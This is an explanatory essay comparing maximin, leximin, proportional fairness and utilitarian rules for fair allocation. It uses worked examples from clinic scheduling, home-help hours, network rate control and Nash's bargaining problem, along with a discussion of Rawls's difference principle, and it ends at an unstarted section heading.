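# Maximin, Leximin and Proportional Fairness: Three Rules for Fair Allocation and Where They Conflict

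## What does it mean to compare allocations by people's utilities?

Maximin, leximin and proportional fairness are three rules for dividing something scarce, such as medical care, money or network capacity, among people or groups. Under maximin, a planner makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Under leximin, the planner does the same but breaks ties by making the second worst-off person as well off as possible, and so on upwards. Under proportional fairness, the planner weighs some people's percentage gains from a change against other people's percentage losses. The usual rival to all three is the utilitarian rule, under which the planner chooses the allocation with the largest total benefit, whoever receives it.

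The rules grew up in separate fields. Nash showed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that a few assumptions about two rational bargainers are enough to single out one agreement, which turned out to be the proportionally fair one. The philosopher John Rawls put the position of the worst-off at the centre of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The economist Amartya Sen worked out in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) what anyone would need to know about people's well-being before rules of this kind make sense. In the 1980s, engineers who had to share the capacity of data networks among users adopted leximin under the name "max-min fairness". The mathematician Frank Kelly then brought proportional fairness to the field in papers on network charging and rate control from 1997 and 1998.

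### A clinic with four days

Suppose a mobile clinic has four days a month to divide between two towns, Ash and Birch. The staff can treat 30 patients a day in Ash but only 10 in Birch, which lies at the end of a bad road.

A *utility* is a number for how much a person or group benefits from an allocation. Here it can be the number of patients treated in a month. A *utility vector* lists everyone's utilities under one allocation. For example, two days in each town gives (60, 20), with Ash written first. Each schedule can then be written as a vector.

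| Schedule | Utility vector (Ash, Birch) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Four days in Ash | (120, 0) | 120 |
| Three in Ash, one in Birch | (90, 10) | 100 |
| Two in each | (60, 20) | 80 |
| One in Ash, three in Birch | (30, 30) | 60 |
| Four days in Birch | (0, 40) | 40 |
| Two in Ash, one in Birch, one lost on the road | (60, 10) | 70 |

The *feasible set* is all the utility vectors that the available resources allow. Here, it consists of the six in the table and any others that result from wasting more days.

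Two days in each town is better than the last row because it gives Birch ten more patients and Ash no fewer. An allocation is *Pareto optimal* when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off, and the other five rows are all Pareto optimal. But this is a weak test of fairness. Moulin (2002) observes in *Cardinal Welfarism* that giving everything to one person is typically Pareto optimal too, as (120, 0) is here.

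The *utilitarian rule* is to choose the allocation with the largest sum of utilities. In the clinic this is (120, 0), because a day in Ash treats 30 patients and a day in Birch treats only 10, so the staff spend every day in Ash. The rule leads to equal shares when everyone benefits in the same way and each extra unit brings a little less than the one before, so people sometimes think of it as egalitarian. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity" and gives a case in which the rule leads to unequal shares. A disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as someone who takes great pleasure in everything. If, for example, utility grows with the square root of income and there is 100 to share, the sum is largest when the disabled person, who already gets less out of money, receives 20 and the other receives 80.

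It also matters whether the schedules can be mixed. If the clinic can only schedule whole days for a single month, its feasible set consists of separate points. But the staff could spend four days in Ash one month and three the next, for a monthly average of (105, 5), halfway between the top two rows. If every mixture of this sort is allowed, the feasible set becomes a solid triangle with corners at (0, 0), (120, 0) and (0, 40). The triangle is a *convex set*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Nash used lotteries to get convexity. If two agreements are available, then so is a coin toss between them, and on the utility scale he used, the utility of a coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes.

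*A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) puts a messier problem, medical triage, into the same form. Patient *i* can expect *a*ᵢ quality-adjusted life years (years of life, with years in poor health counted for less) without treatment and *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ with it, and the treatment costs *c*ᵢ. Each group of patients whose total treatment cost fits the budget gives one utility vector. The planner scores each vector with a *social welfare function*, which turns it into a single number, and picks the one with the highest score. The budget and the medical facts determine which vectors are feasible, but people who agree on both can still disagree about which social welfare function to use.

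### Welfarism

Nash's example was barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat; and each assigns a utility to every object. If Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Nash then represents the deal by the vector (12, 5), which doesn't record which objects changed hands.

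*Welfarism* is the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the utilities in it. The utilitarian rule is welfarist, as Sen points out, and so is judging a state by the utility of its worst-off member. Welfarism leaves out claims, desert and process, for instance whether Birch paid for the van, whether Ash has done anything to deserve less, and whether anyone consulted either town. It also leaves out envy, Moulin adds, since envy is about who holds which goods.

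*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives an argument, credited to the philosopher Robert Goodin, for comparing options only by people's utilities. If everyone is exactly as well off under one option as under another, anyone who calls one of them better is recommending a change that benefits nobody. The paper also presents a theorem about methods that rank options for every possible pattern of utilities. If such a method treats two options as equally good whenever everyone is equally well off in both, and ranks any two options using only the utilities in those two, then it always ranks options by the same ranking of utility vectors.

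The argument depends heavily on the numbers capturing everything that matters to people, and examples in Moulin's chapter cast doubt on that. Suppose a group shares one radio with five stations, and each person likes exactly one station, getting utility 1 while it plays and 0 otherwise. Moulin finds it sensible to give each station time in proportion to its number of fans. If instead five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, the utilities are still ones and zeros, but Moulin thinks it compelling to go to the fullest boat. And if the radio stations carry news from five different home towns, so that listening meets a need, he prefers equal time for each. A welfarist can reply that a life saved and a pleasant song should not have been given the same number, or that different rules suit different kinds of utility. Either way, someone has to know what the numbers measure before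 choosing a rule.

Rawls was not a welfarist. Sen notes that people often attribute the criterion of the worst-off person's utility to Rawls, but that Rawls himself did not hold it. Rawls measured advantage in *primary goods*, things such as income that people need whatever else they want from life. Moulin objects that this only moves the difficulty, because a planner who combines several primary goods into one index imposes the same trade-off between, say, health and wealth on everybody.

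### Levels, gains and percentages

The rules also require different information. Maximin and leximin require only comparisons of *levels*, such as "Birch is worse off than Ash", and don't need numerical utilities. In one of Moulin's examples, three people are to receive two objects each out of six, and all three rank the fifteen possible pairs in the same order. The planner can see who does worst under each division, and can therefore apply leximin without knowing how much better one pair is than another.

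The utilitarian rule requires comparing *gains*, as in "Ash gains more than Birch loses", but not levels. If a resident doctor in Ash already treats 500 patients a month, a clinic day still adds 30 there and only 10 in Birch, so the best schedule stays the same. But the gains must be measured in the same units. Suppose the clerk in Birch records visits instead of patients, and each patient there makes four visits. A day in Birch now scores 40 against Ash's 30, so a planner who maximises the total sends the clinic to Birch all month.

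Proportional fairness depends on percentage changes, so the clerk's mistake does not affect it. Starting from (60, 20), moving one day to Ash raises Ash's utility by 50 per cent and cuts Birch's by 50 per cent, and Birch's cut is the same if the clerk writes 80 visits falling to 40. But if Ash's utility includes the resident doctor's 500 patients, the extra day takes it from 560 to 590, a gain of only about 5 per cent. Proportional fairness therefore requires a meaningful zero for each party's utility, but not a common unit.

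Raschka (2024), in *Essays in Welfare Economics*, shows that the choice of rule can depend on whether planners can compare levels, gains or both. Raschka's principle is that when one person gains, one loses and nobody else is affected, the change is an improvement only if the gain is larger than the loss or the gainer starts out lower than the loser ends up. Moving from (120, 0) to (90, 10) meets only the condition on levels, since Birch starts at 0 and Ash ends at 90. Moving back meets only the condition on gains, since Ash gains 30 and Birch loses 10. Combined with the requirement that a benefit to someone at no cost to others is always an improvement, the principle leads to leximin when planners can compare levels but not gains, and to the utilitarian rule when they can compare gains but not levels. This doesn't settle the clinic's schedule, because patients can be compared both ways,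 and Raschka finds that a whole class of rules is then possible.

A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that few ways of ranking allocations remain if we cannot compare utilities between people at all. In Blackorby and Bossert's version, no ranking of utility vectors can treat people impartially and respect unanimous improvements if it uses only each person's own utility scale, whose unit and zero are both arbitrary. Proportional fairness avoids this result because its zeros are not arbitrary.

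### Natural units and normalised utility

Some benefits, such as patients treated, life-years and transmission rates in bits per second, are measured in a unit that everybody shares. They also have an obvious zero, so "Ash gets three times as much as Birch" makes sense. Nebel (2024) describes a scale on which such ratios between people are meaningful as the strongest on which welfare could plausibly be measured. Any of the rules can be applied to data of this kind. However, the same amount may not matter equally to everyone. A ten-minute delay may make one traveller miss a connection and make no difference to another.

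Delay has a further problem. It can be measured in minutes, but less delay is better, so the natural utility is a negative number, and percentages of negative numbers aren't useful. The planner has to pick a bad outcome as zero and count upwards from it. Moulin works through the equivalent problem for distance, with a facility to be built somewhere along a street one unit long. Suppose someone lives at 0.6 and the site moves from 0.3 to 0.4. If utility is 1 minus the distance, this person's utility rises from 0.7 to 0.8, a gain of 14 per cent. If zero is instead set at the worst site for this person, the far end of the street, utility rises from 0.3 to 0.4, a gain of 33 per cent. The absolute gain is 0.1 both times, so the choice of zero matters to a proportionally fair planner but not to a utilitarian one.

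People's tastes can't be measured on a common scale. Moulin gives cake and art as examples. But one person's preferences can be given numbers, as Nash did using gambles. Smith might be indifferent between a Buick for certain and a 70 per cent chance of a Cadillac with nothing otherwise. If getting nothing is assigned 0 and the Cadillac 100, the Buick gets 70. Any other zero and positive unit would describe Smith's preferences just as well, and we can't tell from the 70 whether Smith wants the Buick more than Jones does. Nash set the zero at the outcome where the two bargainers fail to agree, and left the units free.

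When nothing fixes the units of utility, people have an incentive to misreport. Moulin shows that listeners benefit from exaggerating how much they love their station if a utilitarian runs the radio, and from understating it if an egalitarian does. Another way to fix the units is to choose them so that equal gains in utility are equally important by definition, which makes the utilitarian rule automatically correct. Sen calls this approach "non-controversial mainly because it says so little".

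A more common remedy is *normalised utility*, which is a person's utility divided by the most that person could get in the feasible set. Ash could get at most 120 patients and Birch at most 40, so (60, 20) becomes (½, ½) and (30, 30) becomes (¼, ¾). The numbers now have a common range whatever the original units were. Normalising doesn't affect percentage changes, so proportional fairness gives the same schedule as before, but it does affect the other comparisons. The towns were level at (30, 30), and now Ash is worse off. A day is worth a quarter in either town, so all five Pareto optimal schedules have a total of 1 and the utilitarian rule no longer favours any of them.

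Normalising is therefore a contestable decision about fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry describes a modest person content with cheap food and another whom only caviar satisfies. If each is scored against their own best outcome, the two count as equally well off when one has cheap food and the other has caviar. A normalised score can also change just because the maximum does. If a new road let the staff treat 20 patients a day in Birch, its maximum would double to 80, and the score for a month with 20 patients would fall from ½ to ¼ although nobody in Birch had lost anything. Morreau and Weymark (2016) criticise the standard framework of welfare economics for failing to separate real changes in well-being from changes in the scale of measurement, and normalised scores make the two easy to confuse. Normalising can also favour people who are easier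 to serve. A planner who equalises normalised utilities in the clinic example picks (60, 20), which treats three times as many patients in the town that was easier to serve. Chen and Hooker note the same tendency in the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining rule, which gives each party an equal fraction of its potential gain and so tends to favour those with greater opportunity.

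## What do maximin and leximin ask for, and how do they differ?

A planner who follows *maximin* chooses a feasible vector whose lowest utility is as high as possible. In symbols, the planner maximises min(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) over the feasible set. In the clinic example, the lowest utilities of the five Pareto optimal schedules are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 0, so the planner picks one day in Ash and three in Birch, which gives (30, 30).

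To compare two vectors under *leximin*, a planner sorts each from lowest to highest and finds the first position where the sorted lists differ. The vector with the higher number at that position is better. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) defines this formally, with *u*₍₁₎ ≤ *u*₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ *u*₍ₙ₎ denoting the sorted entries of *u*. The vector *u* is leximin-better than *v* if there is a position *k* such that *u*₍ⱼ₎ = *v*₍ⱼ₎ for every *j* below *k*, and *u*₍ₖ₎ > *v*₍ₖ₎.

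In one example, a group of three has options with sorted vectors (1, 10, 15), (1, 40, 60) and (2, 20, 30). Leximin ranks (2, 20, 30) first because its lowest value is 2, while the lowest value in the others is 1. Since the other two have the same lowest value, leximin compares their second-lowest values and ranks (1, 40, 60) above (1, 10, 15) because 40 is more than 10. Sorting also means that it doesn't matter who gets which number, so (60, 30) and (30, 60) are equally good.

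### Dividing 12 units

Suppose a council has 12 hours of home help a week for three people. Ana can use at most 2 hours, Ben 4 and Cleo 10, and each person's utility is the number of hours they use. Ana's limit means the lowest utility can't go above 2, so any allocation that gives everyone at least 2 hours is maximin-optimal. That includes (2, 2, 2), which leaves 6 hours idle.

A leximin planner then raises the second-lowest utility as far as possible, to 4, and gives Cleo the remaining 6 hours. The result is (2, 4, 6).

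The clinic example does not show this difference because (30, 30) is both equal and Pareto optimal, which makes it the only maximin choice. Any other vector with a lowest utility of 30 would give everyone at least 30 and someone more, so (30, 30) would not be Pareto optimal.

This kind of waste is a practical problem. *Multicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation* (Ogryczak, 2005) describes a planner choosing sites for public facilities when one client lives far from every possible site. Under maximin, only the distance to that client counts, so the planner has no reason to prefer any particular arrangement for everyone else. At least one maximin-optimal allocation is always Pareto optimal, but when several allocations are maximin-optimal, optimisation software returns one of them more or less at random.

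Leximin-optimal allocations are Pareto optimal. If one person could gain without anyone else losing, the change would raise the sorted list at some position and lower it at none, so leximin would prefer the new allocation.

### Finding the leximin allocation

Engineers call the simplest method *water-filling*. The planner starts everyone at 0 and raises all the utilities at the same pace. At 2 hours each, Ana can use no more, so the planner freezes Ana's share and keeps raising Ben's and Cleo's. At 4 hours each, Ben can use no more either. The planner has now handed out 10 hours, and the last 2 go to Cleo.

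People's shares can also stop rising because something they share has run out. *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications* (Radunović and Le Boudec, 2006) gives an example with two data flows that travel to the same destination. Flow A crosses a link with capacity 7 and flow B a link with capacity 3, and then both cross a link with capacity 8. The two rates rise together to 3, which fills B's own link. A's rate then rises to 5, which fills the shared link. The leximin rates for A and B are therefore (5, 3).

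Water-filling works if the planner can always lower one person's utility without changing anyone else's. This condition can fail when people share a burden. Suppose two servers must together send a client at least 7 units of data, and server B can send at most 3. The heaviest load is as light as possible when server A sends 4 and B sends 3. But water-filling starts from equal loads, which can deliver at most 6 units because of B's limit.

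For convex feasible sets in general, a planner can instead solve a sequence of ordinary optimisation problems. Ogryczak, Pióro and Tomaszewski (2005), in *Telecommunications network design and max-min optimization problem*, set out the steps:

1. Find the highest floor *T* such that some feasible vector gives everyone at least *T*.
2. For each person who is exactly at *T*, find the most that person could get while everyone else keeps at least *T*. If the answer is *T*, the person is blocked, and the planner fixes their utility there.
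3. Find the highest floor for the people who are not yet blocked, while the blocked people keep what they have. Repeat until everyone is blocked.

For the home help the floors are 2, 4 and 6, and they block Ana, Ben and Cleo in turn.

At least one person is blocked in every round, so *n* people need at most *n* rounds. To see why, suppose nobody were blocked at *T*. Then for each person there would be a feasible vector giving that person more than *T* and everyone else at least *T*. The average of these vectors would give everyone more than *T*, and it would be feasible because the set is convex, so *T* would not have been the highest floor.

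The argument fails without convexity. If the only options are (1, 3) and (2, 1), the highest floor is 1, but neither person is blocked, because each gets more than 1 in one of the options. The planner has nobody to fix at that level and can't start the next round, although leximin favours (1, 3).

Ogryczak and his co-authors get round this by maximising the lowest utility, then the sum of the two lowest, then the sum of the three lowest, and so on. This gives the same answer as leximin: if two vectors have the same lowest utility, the one with the larger sum of the two lowest also has the higher second-lowest. It also avoids sorting, because the sum of the *k* lowest utilities equals the largest value, over all numbers *r*, of

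*kr* − Σᵢ max(*r* − *u*ᵢ, 0).

For (2, 4, 6) and *k* = 2, setting *r* to 5 gives 10 − 3 − 1 = 6, which is 2 + 4. Standard software can handle expressions like this, but with 1,000 people they add about a million variables and a million constraints. Śliwiński (2024) proposes two approximations that make the problem smaller.

The method of sums is also safer when the solver is inexact, because it always ends. Hartman and colleagues consider two people sharing one unit, with a solver that returns a floor of 0.49 when the true answer is 0.5. Either person could then have 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so neither counts as blocked and the round-by-round procedure may never end.

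### "No one can gain except at the expense of someone with no more"

Network engineers usually define max-min fairness without sorting. A feasible vector *u* is *max-min fair* if every feasible vector *v* that gives some person *s* more than *u* does also gives less to some person *t* who had no more than *s* in *u*. In symbols, if *v*ₛ > *u*ₛ then there is a *t* with *v*ₜ < *u*ₜ ≤ *u*ₛ.

The allocation (2, 4, 6) meets this condition. Ana and Ben can't use more, and Cleo could gain only by taking hours from Ana or Ben, who have fewer. The allocation (2, 3, 7) doesn't meet it, because Ben could gain an hour by taking one from Cleo, who has more.

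If a max-min fair vector exists, it is the only leximin-best one. Compare a max-min fair *u* with any other feasible *v*. Among the people whose utility differs between the two, take those who are worst off in *u*, and call their utility there *m*. At least one of them must lose in the move to *v*, because if any of them gains, max-min fairness requires a loss for someone who had at most *m*, and that person is also in this group. Everyone who had less than *m* stays the same. So *v* has all of *u*'s entries below *m* and at least one more, which makes it worse by leximin.

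Radunović and Le Boudec prove that a max-min fair vector exists whenever the feasible set is convex and bounded and includes its boundary. One also exists if we apply a continuous increasing function to each person's utility, even though the new set may not be convex. For instance, if the utility of a data flow is the square of its rate, the max-min fair vector in the example above is (25, 9), which corresponds to the same rates as before, 5 and 3.

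On other sets, a leximin-best allocation may not be max-min fair. Suppose the only options are (3, 1) and (1, 2). Leximin favours (3, 1), because its sorted list, (1, 3), ranks above (1, 2). But (3, 1) is not max-min fair, because moving to (1, 2) raises the second person's share and lowers only that of the first, who had more. If the options are (1, 3) and (3, 1), both are leximin-best and neither is max-min fair. Radunović and Le Boudec knew of no real network with a feasible set like these, but indivisible goods can easily produce one, as when a single prize must go to one of two people.

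### Why leximin has no welfare function

Maximin scores each vector by its lowest utility and chooses the vector with the highest score. But when utilities can be any real numbers, no scoring function always gives the leximin-better vector the higher score.

Suppose there were such a function *W* for two people. For any number *a* between 0 and 1, the vector (*a*, 3) is better than (*a*, 2), so there is a gap between *W*(*a*, 2) and *W*(*a*, 3). If *b* is a larger number between 0 and 1, then (*b*, 2) is better than (*a*, 3) because its lowest utility is higher, so the gap for *b* lies entirely above the gap for *a*. Each gap contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, and since no two gaps overlap, every number between 0 and 1 would have a different fraction. That is impossible, because we can arrange all the fractions in one endless list, but no such list can contain every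 number between 0 and 1.

The difficulty disappears if utilities come in steps and have an upper limit. In the clinic example, where both towns' utilities are whole numbers from 0 to 120, the planner can score a schedule as 121 times the lower utility plus the higher one. This gives 3,660 for (30, 30) and 2,480 for (60, 20). One more patient in the worse-off town outweighs any possible change in the other. Finer steps require a larger weight, and leximin is the limit as the ratio between the weights grows without bound. It is also the limit of alpha-fairness, a smoother family of welfare functions.

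### Tiny changes for the worst-off

These enormous weights also matter ethically. Ogryczak points out that (0.02, 0.02) is better than (0.01, 1) under leximin, as it is under maximin. Choosing it means one person gives up 0.98 so that another can gain 0.01. With many people, everyone else may have to make such a sacrifice for one person's tiny gain.

Small errors can therefore matter a great deal. Hartman and colleagues give an example in which the leximin-optimal utilities are (1, 2, 3) but (0.9, 1000, 1000) is also feasible. If the planner has overestimated the worst-off person's utility in the first option by slightly more than 0.1, the second option is the correct choice.

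This makes it hard to say what "approximately leximin" should mean. If we accept any vector in which each sorted entry is at least 90 per cent of its optimal value, we accept (0.9, 1.8, 2.7), although (0.9, 1000, 1000) is available and far better. If we instead require 90 per cent of the best second-lowest utility available once the lowest may fall to 0.9, the second-lowest must be at least 900, which rules out the true optimum (1, 2, 3). Hartman and colleagues accept a vector unless some other feasible vector is at least as good in every lower position and better by more than the permitted margin in the next. They prove that, by this standard, a solver that gets within 10 per cent on each single problem comes within about 11 per cent of leximin overall, however many people there are.

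### Rawls's difference principle

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, Rawls's difference principle led economists who study redistribution to pay some attention to maximin as well as to total benefit. The principle is that social and economic inequalities should be "to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged" (Rawls, *A Theory of Justice*, 1971, revised edition 1999). For example, entrepreneurs may have better prospects than unskilled workers only if reducing the entrepreneurs' prospects would also worsen the workers'. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over the principle, so no gain in income can justify giving them up.

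The difference principle differs from maximin of utilities partly in what counts as being badly off. Rawls's index of primary goods covers chiefly income, wealth and positions of authority, not the satisfaction people get from them. A planner who maximins utilities would give extra money to the disabled person in Sen's example, who gets less utility from it, but under the difference principle two people with the same index are equally well off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* reports that critics have attacked Rawls on this point, and that he agreed it would be unfair to use the same index for people with serious disabilities. He answered that other principles, such as those governing health care, should cover their needs.

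The difference principle is also about institutions. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, formalise it as maximising the lower of two numbers. This has the same form as maximin, but the numbers are what typical members of two social classes can expect over a lifetime, and each feasible pair results from a whole political and economic system.

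Rawls denies that the principle is meant for dividing a fixed stock among particular people. In his view, the abstract question of whether one such division is better than another has no answer. When people must share a stock that none of them produced and nobody has a prior claim to, as with the 12 hours of home help, Rawls thinks it natural to go by desires and needs, "or even to maximize the net balance of satisfaction". So Rawls is a poor authority for using maximin on problems like the clinic's.

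The same gap affects Rawls's defence against the charge of oversensitivity. Rawls admits it seems extraordinary that the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replies that such cases do not arise, because in a competitive economy with equal liberties and open positions, large gains at the top bring more than pennies to the bottom. Whether or not this is true of whole societies, it doesn't help a planner with a fixed budget, who may well find that a very small gain for the worst-off requires large losses for everyone else.

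Rawls also describes a "lexical difference principle", which is leximin applied to social classes, but expects that it will rarely be needed, for much the same reason. He avoided the name "maximin criterion" in the book because economists already used "maximin" for a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to take the option whose worst outcome is best. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he accepted the name but insisted that the rule for fairness and the rule for uncertainty are "two very different things". The link between the two rules is central to his dispute with the economist John Harsanyi.

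### What "max-min fair" means in practice

Operations researchers, like engineers, often call leximin "max-min fair". *Fair Optimization and Networks* (Ogryczak, Luss and colleagues, 2014) treats "lexicographic maximin optimization" and "max-min fairness" as the same thing. Other names for leximin include "lexicographic min-max", "lexicographic max-ordering" and "leximax". "Max-min" without "fair" more often means plain maximin.

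The utilities are often normalised too. In one of the network design problems from the 2005 paper by Ogryczak, Pióro and Tomaszewski, an operator has to cut traffic to free up spare capacity in case a link fails. The operator divides each customer's remaining traffic by that customer's usual volume and applies leximin to the fractions. If the council did the same with home help, dividing each person's hours by the most they can use, everyone would get three-quarters of their maximum, or (1.5, 3, 7.5). Ana and Ben would lose hours to Cleo, who already had the most.

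Work on fair outreach, where a planner decides whom to contact with health information, for example, often uses "maximin" for a weaker rule. The planner sets a minimum share of each group that the programme must reach, then maximises the total number of people reached. If the council applied this rule with a minimum of 2 hours each, it could choose (2, 2, 8) just as well as (2, 4, 6). Ben gets 2 more hours in the second, but both use all 12 hours.

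## What does proportional fairness ask for?

Suppose the clinic's staff can mix schedules from month to month and now spend two days in each town, which gives (60, 20). Moving a day from Birch to Ash would raise Ash's total by 50 per cent and lower Birch's by 50 per cent, so the percentage changes add up to zero. The same is true of a move to any other split, because a day is half of what each town now has.

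An allocation is *proportionally fair* when no feasible move gives a positive sum of percentage changes. The split (60, 20) meets this condition, but (90, 10) does not, because moving a day back to Birch would double the number of patients there and reduce the number at Ash by only a third.

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, used this condition to describe how a network should share its capacity. In symbols, a feasible vector *p* with every entry above zero is proportionally fair if every feasible vector *u* satisfies

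Σᵢ (*u*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ ≤ 0.

Each term is one person's percentage change, written as a fraction. Adding 1 to each of the *n* terms gives a form that is easier to calculate with:

Σᵢ *u*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ ≤ *n*.

If the clinic spends *a* days in Ash, the left side is 30*a*/60 + 10(4 − *a*)/20, which equals 2 for every value of *a*. Leaving days unused makes it smaller.

The proportionally fair split gives the towns equal time but very unequal numbers of patients. Proportional fairness divides a single resource equally whenever each person's benefit is a fixed amount per unit of it. The split therefore doesn't depend on how much good a day does in each town.

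### From percentages to a product

The *Nash welfare* of an allocation is the product of everyone's utilities. It is 1,200 for (60, 20), 900 for both (90, 10) and (30, 30), and 0 when one town gets all four days. On a convex feasible set, the proportionally fair allocation is the one with the largest Nash welfare.

The slope of ln *u* is 1/*u*, so a small gain *d* raises ln *u* by about *d*/*u*, the gain as a fraction of what the person already has. When an allocation changes slightly, the sum of the logarithms therefore changes by about the sum of everyone's percentage changes. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the allocation with the largest sum of logarithms also has the largest product.

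Now suppose that *p* has the largest sum of logarithms in a convex feasible set, and take any other feasible vector *u*. Convexity allows the planner to go just a fraction *t* of the way from *p* to *u*. The sum of logarithms at that point is

*F*(*t*) = Σᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ + *t*(*u*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)),

and its slope at *t* = 0 is

*F*′(0) = Σᵢ (*u*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ.

The sum of logarithms is largest at *p*, so a small step towards *u* cannot raise it. This slope is therefore at most zero, which is the condition for proportional fairness.

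The converse holds even without convexity. If *p* is proportionally fair, the ratios *u*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ have an average of at most 1 for every feasible *u*. The geometric mean is never larger than the average, so the product of the ratios is also at most 1, and *u* cannot have a larger product than *p*. The products can be equal only if every ratio is 1, which means *u* = *p*. Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015) prove in *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* that feasible sets of any shape have at most one proportionally fair utility vector, and that this vector maximises the product if it exists.

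### Nash's bargain

Nash arrived at the product while studying a different question, what two rational people could each expect from a negotiation. He put the zero at the *disagreement point*, the utilities they get if they make no deal, so each utility measures a gain from the deal. His assumptions rule out every deal except the one with the largest product of gains.

Nash's proof already contains the percentage condition. He rescales the two utilities so that the best product is at (1, 1), and then shows that no feasible point has *u*₁ + *u*₂ > 2. If a feasible point did, some point on the line segment between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. When *p* is (1, 1), the inequality *u*₁ + *u*₂ ≤ 2 is the condition for proportional fairness.

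In Nash's barter example, Bill's gain of 12 and Jack's of 5 have a product of 60. The book is worth 2 to Bill, or 17 per cent of Bill's gain, and 4 to Jack, or 80 per cent of Jack's, so Jack should have it. The closest case is the ball, worth 17 per cent of Bill's gain and 20 per cent of Jack's. The same test on all nine objects gives Jack the book, whip, ball, bat and hat, and Bill the rest, which is the deal Nash found. Any other deal would give at least one object to the person for whom it is the smaller percentage. For example, if Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56.

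According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023), *Fairness in Network Optimal Flow Control* (Mazumdar, Mason and Douligeris, 1991) was the first paper to apply the idea to telecommunications. The 1991 paper scores each user's service as the data rate divided by the average delay, and proposes running the network to maximize the product of the scores.

### Changing the units and moving the zero

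Multiplying one person's utility by 4 multiplies the product of utilities by 4 for every allocation, so the same allocation still has the largest product. So nobody gains by exaggerating all their benefits by the same factor.

Other lies can still work. Suppose seven people share a radio with three stations. Two like only station A, three like A and B, one likes B and C, and one likes only C. Each person's utility is the share of airtime that goes to stations they like. The proportionally fair shares are 2/3 for A, 1/12 for B and 1/4 for C, so the person who likes B and C hears a station they like a third of the time. If they claim to like only B, the shares become 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C, and they hear a station they like three-sevenths of the time. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) use a group with these tastes as an example in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget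 Division*, and prove that no lie can more than double a person's utility when the planner maximises the product of everyone's utilities. For leximin, the largest possible gain from lying grows with the number of options.

Changing the zero point of a utility scale does change the allocation. If the planner counts the resident doctor's 500 patients in Ash's utility, the clinic should spend all four days in Birch. That gives utilities of (500, 40), and moving one day to Ash would raise Ash's utility by 6 per cent but cut Birch's by 25 per cent.

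A disagreement point can move the result the other way. Suppose that if the towns fail to agree, the health ministry will send the clinic to Ash for two days and leave it idle for the other two. The disagreement point is then (60, 0), and the best deal is three days in Ash. This gives gains of 30 and 10, so Ash gets 90 patients and Birch gets 10. This may be a good prediction of what the towns would agree to, but a planner who wants a fair schedule has to ask whether Ash deserves to benefit from its stronger position. Mazumdar and colleagues face the same choice of starting point in networks, where it could be no service at all or the service users get when each pursues only their own interest.

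### Prices in a network

A network can reach the proportionally fair rates without anyone calculating them centrally. Suppose two links in a row each have a capacity of 6. One user sends data over both links, and each link also has one local user. Each user pays 12 a second. Each link charges a price per unit of data rate, and a user's rate is their payment divided by the total price along their route.

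If both prices start at 2, the long-distance user pays 4 per unit and gets a rate of 3, while the local users get 6 each. Each link would then need to carry 9 units but can carry only 6, so the prices go up. At a price of 4, the rates would be 1.5 and 3, which leaves spare capacity, so the prices come down. At a price of 3, the long-distance user gets 2 and each local user gets 4, which exactly fills both links.

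We can use the prices to check that (2, 4, 4) is proportionally fair. At a price of 3 per unit on each link, each user pays 12 for these rates. A user's bill is proportional to their rate, so under any other feasible rates, their new bill divided by 12 equals their new rate divided by their old one. Each link carries at most 6 units and brings in at most 18, so the three new bills add up to at most 36. The three ratios therefore add up to at most 3, as the condition requires.

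*Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* (Kelly, 2003) describes two ways to reach these rates. In the first, the links adjust their prices as above. In the second, links signal when they are congested, and each user's software steadily raises its rate and cuts it in proportion to the signals it receives. Both methods settle at the same rates, although the software doesn't know how many other users share a link or even how many links the data crosses. Kelly and colleagues prove this by identifying a single quantity for the whole network that keeps improving until the rates stop changing. Delays in the signals can make this process unstable, and much of Kelly's later paper is about how to prevent that.

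The payments act as weights. A user who pays twice as much as another on the same route counts twice as much in the sum of percentage changes and gets twice the rate. Kelly shows that if users choose their own payments, treating prices as fixed and weighing the payment against how much they value speed, the network ends up maximising the sum of their utilities minus the cost of congestion. But if they pay in real money, richer users can buy larger shares. In a cooperative network, users can instead agree on the weights. A planner can also weight groups by size. If Ash gets three times Birch's weight because it has three times as many residents, the clinic should spend three days in Ash and one in Birch.

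The internet did not work quite like this. Computers controlled how fast they sent data using a method called TCP. In Kelly's model of the version in use at the time, the long-distance user would get about 2.5 and each local user about 3.5 if signals took equally long on every route. Leximin would give each user 3. TCP also gave lower rates to users whose signals took longer to travel there and back.

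### Buying with equal money

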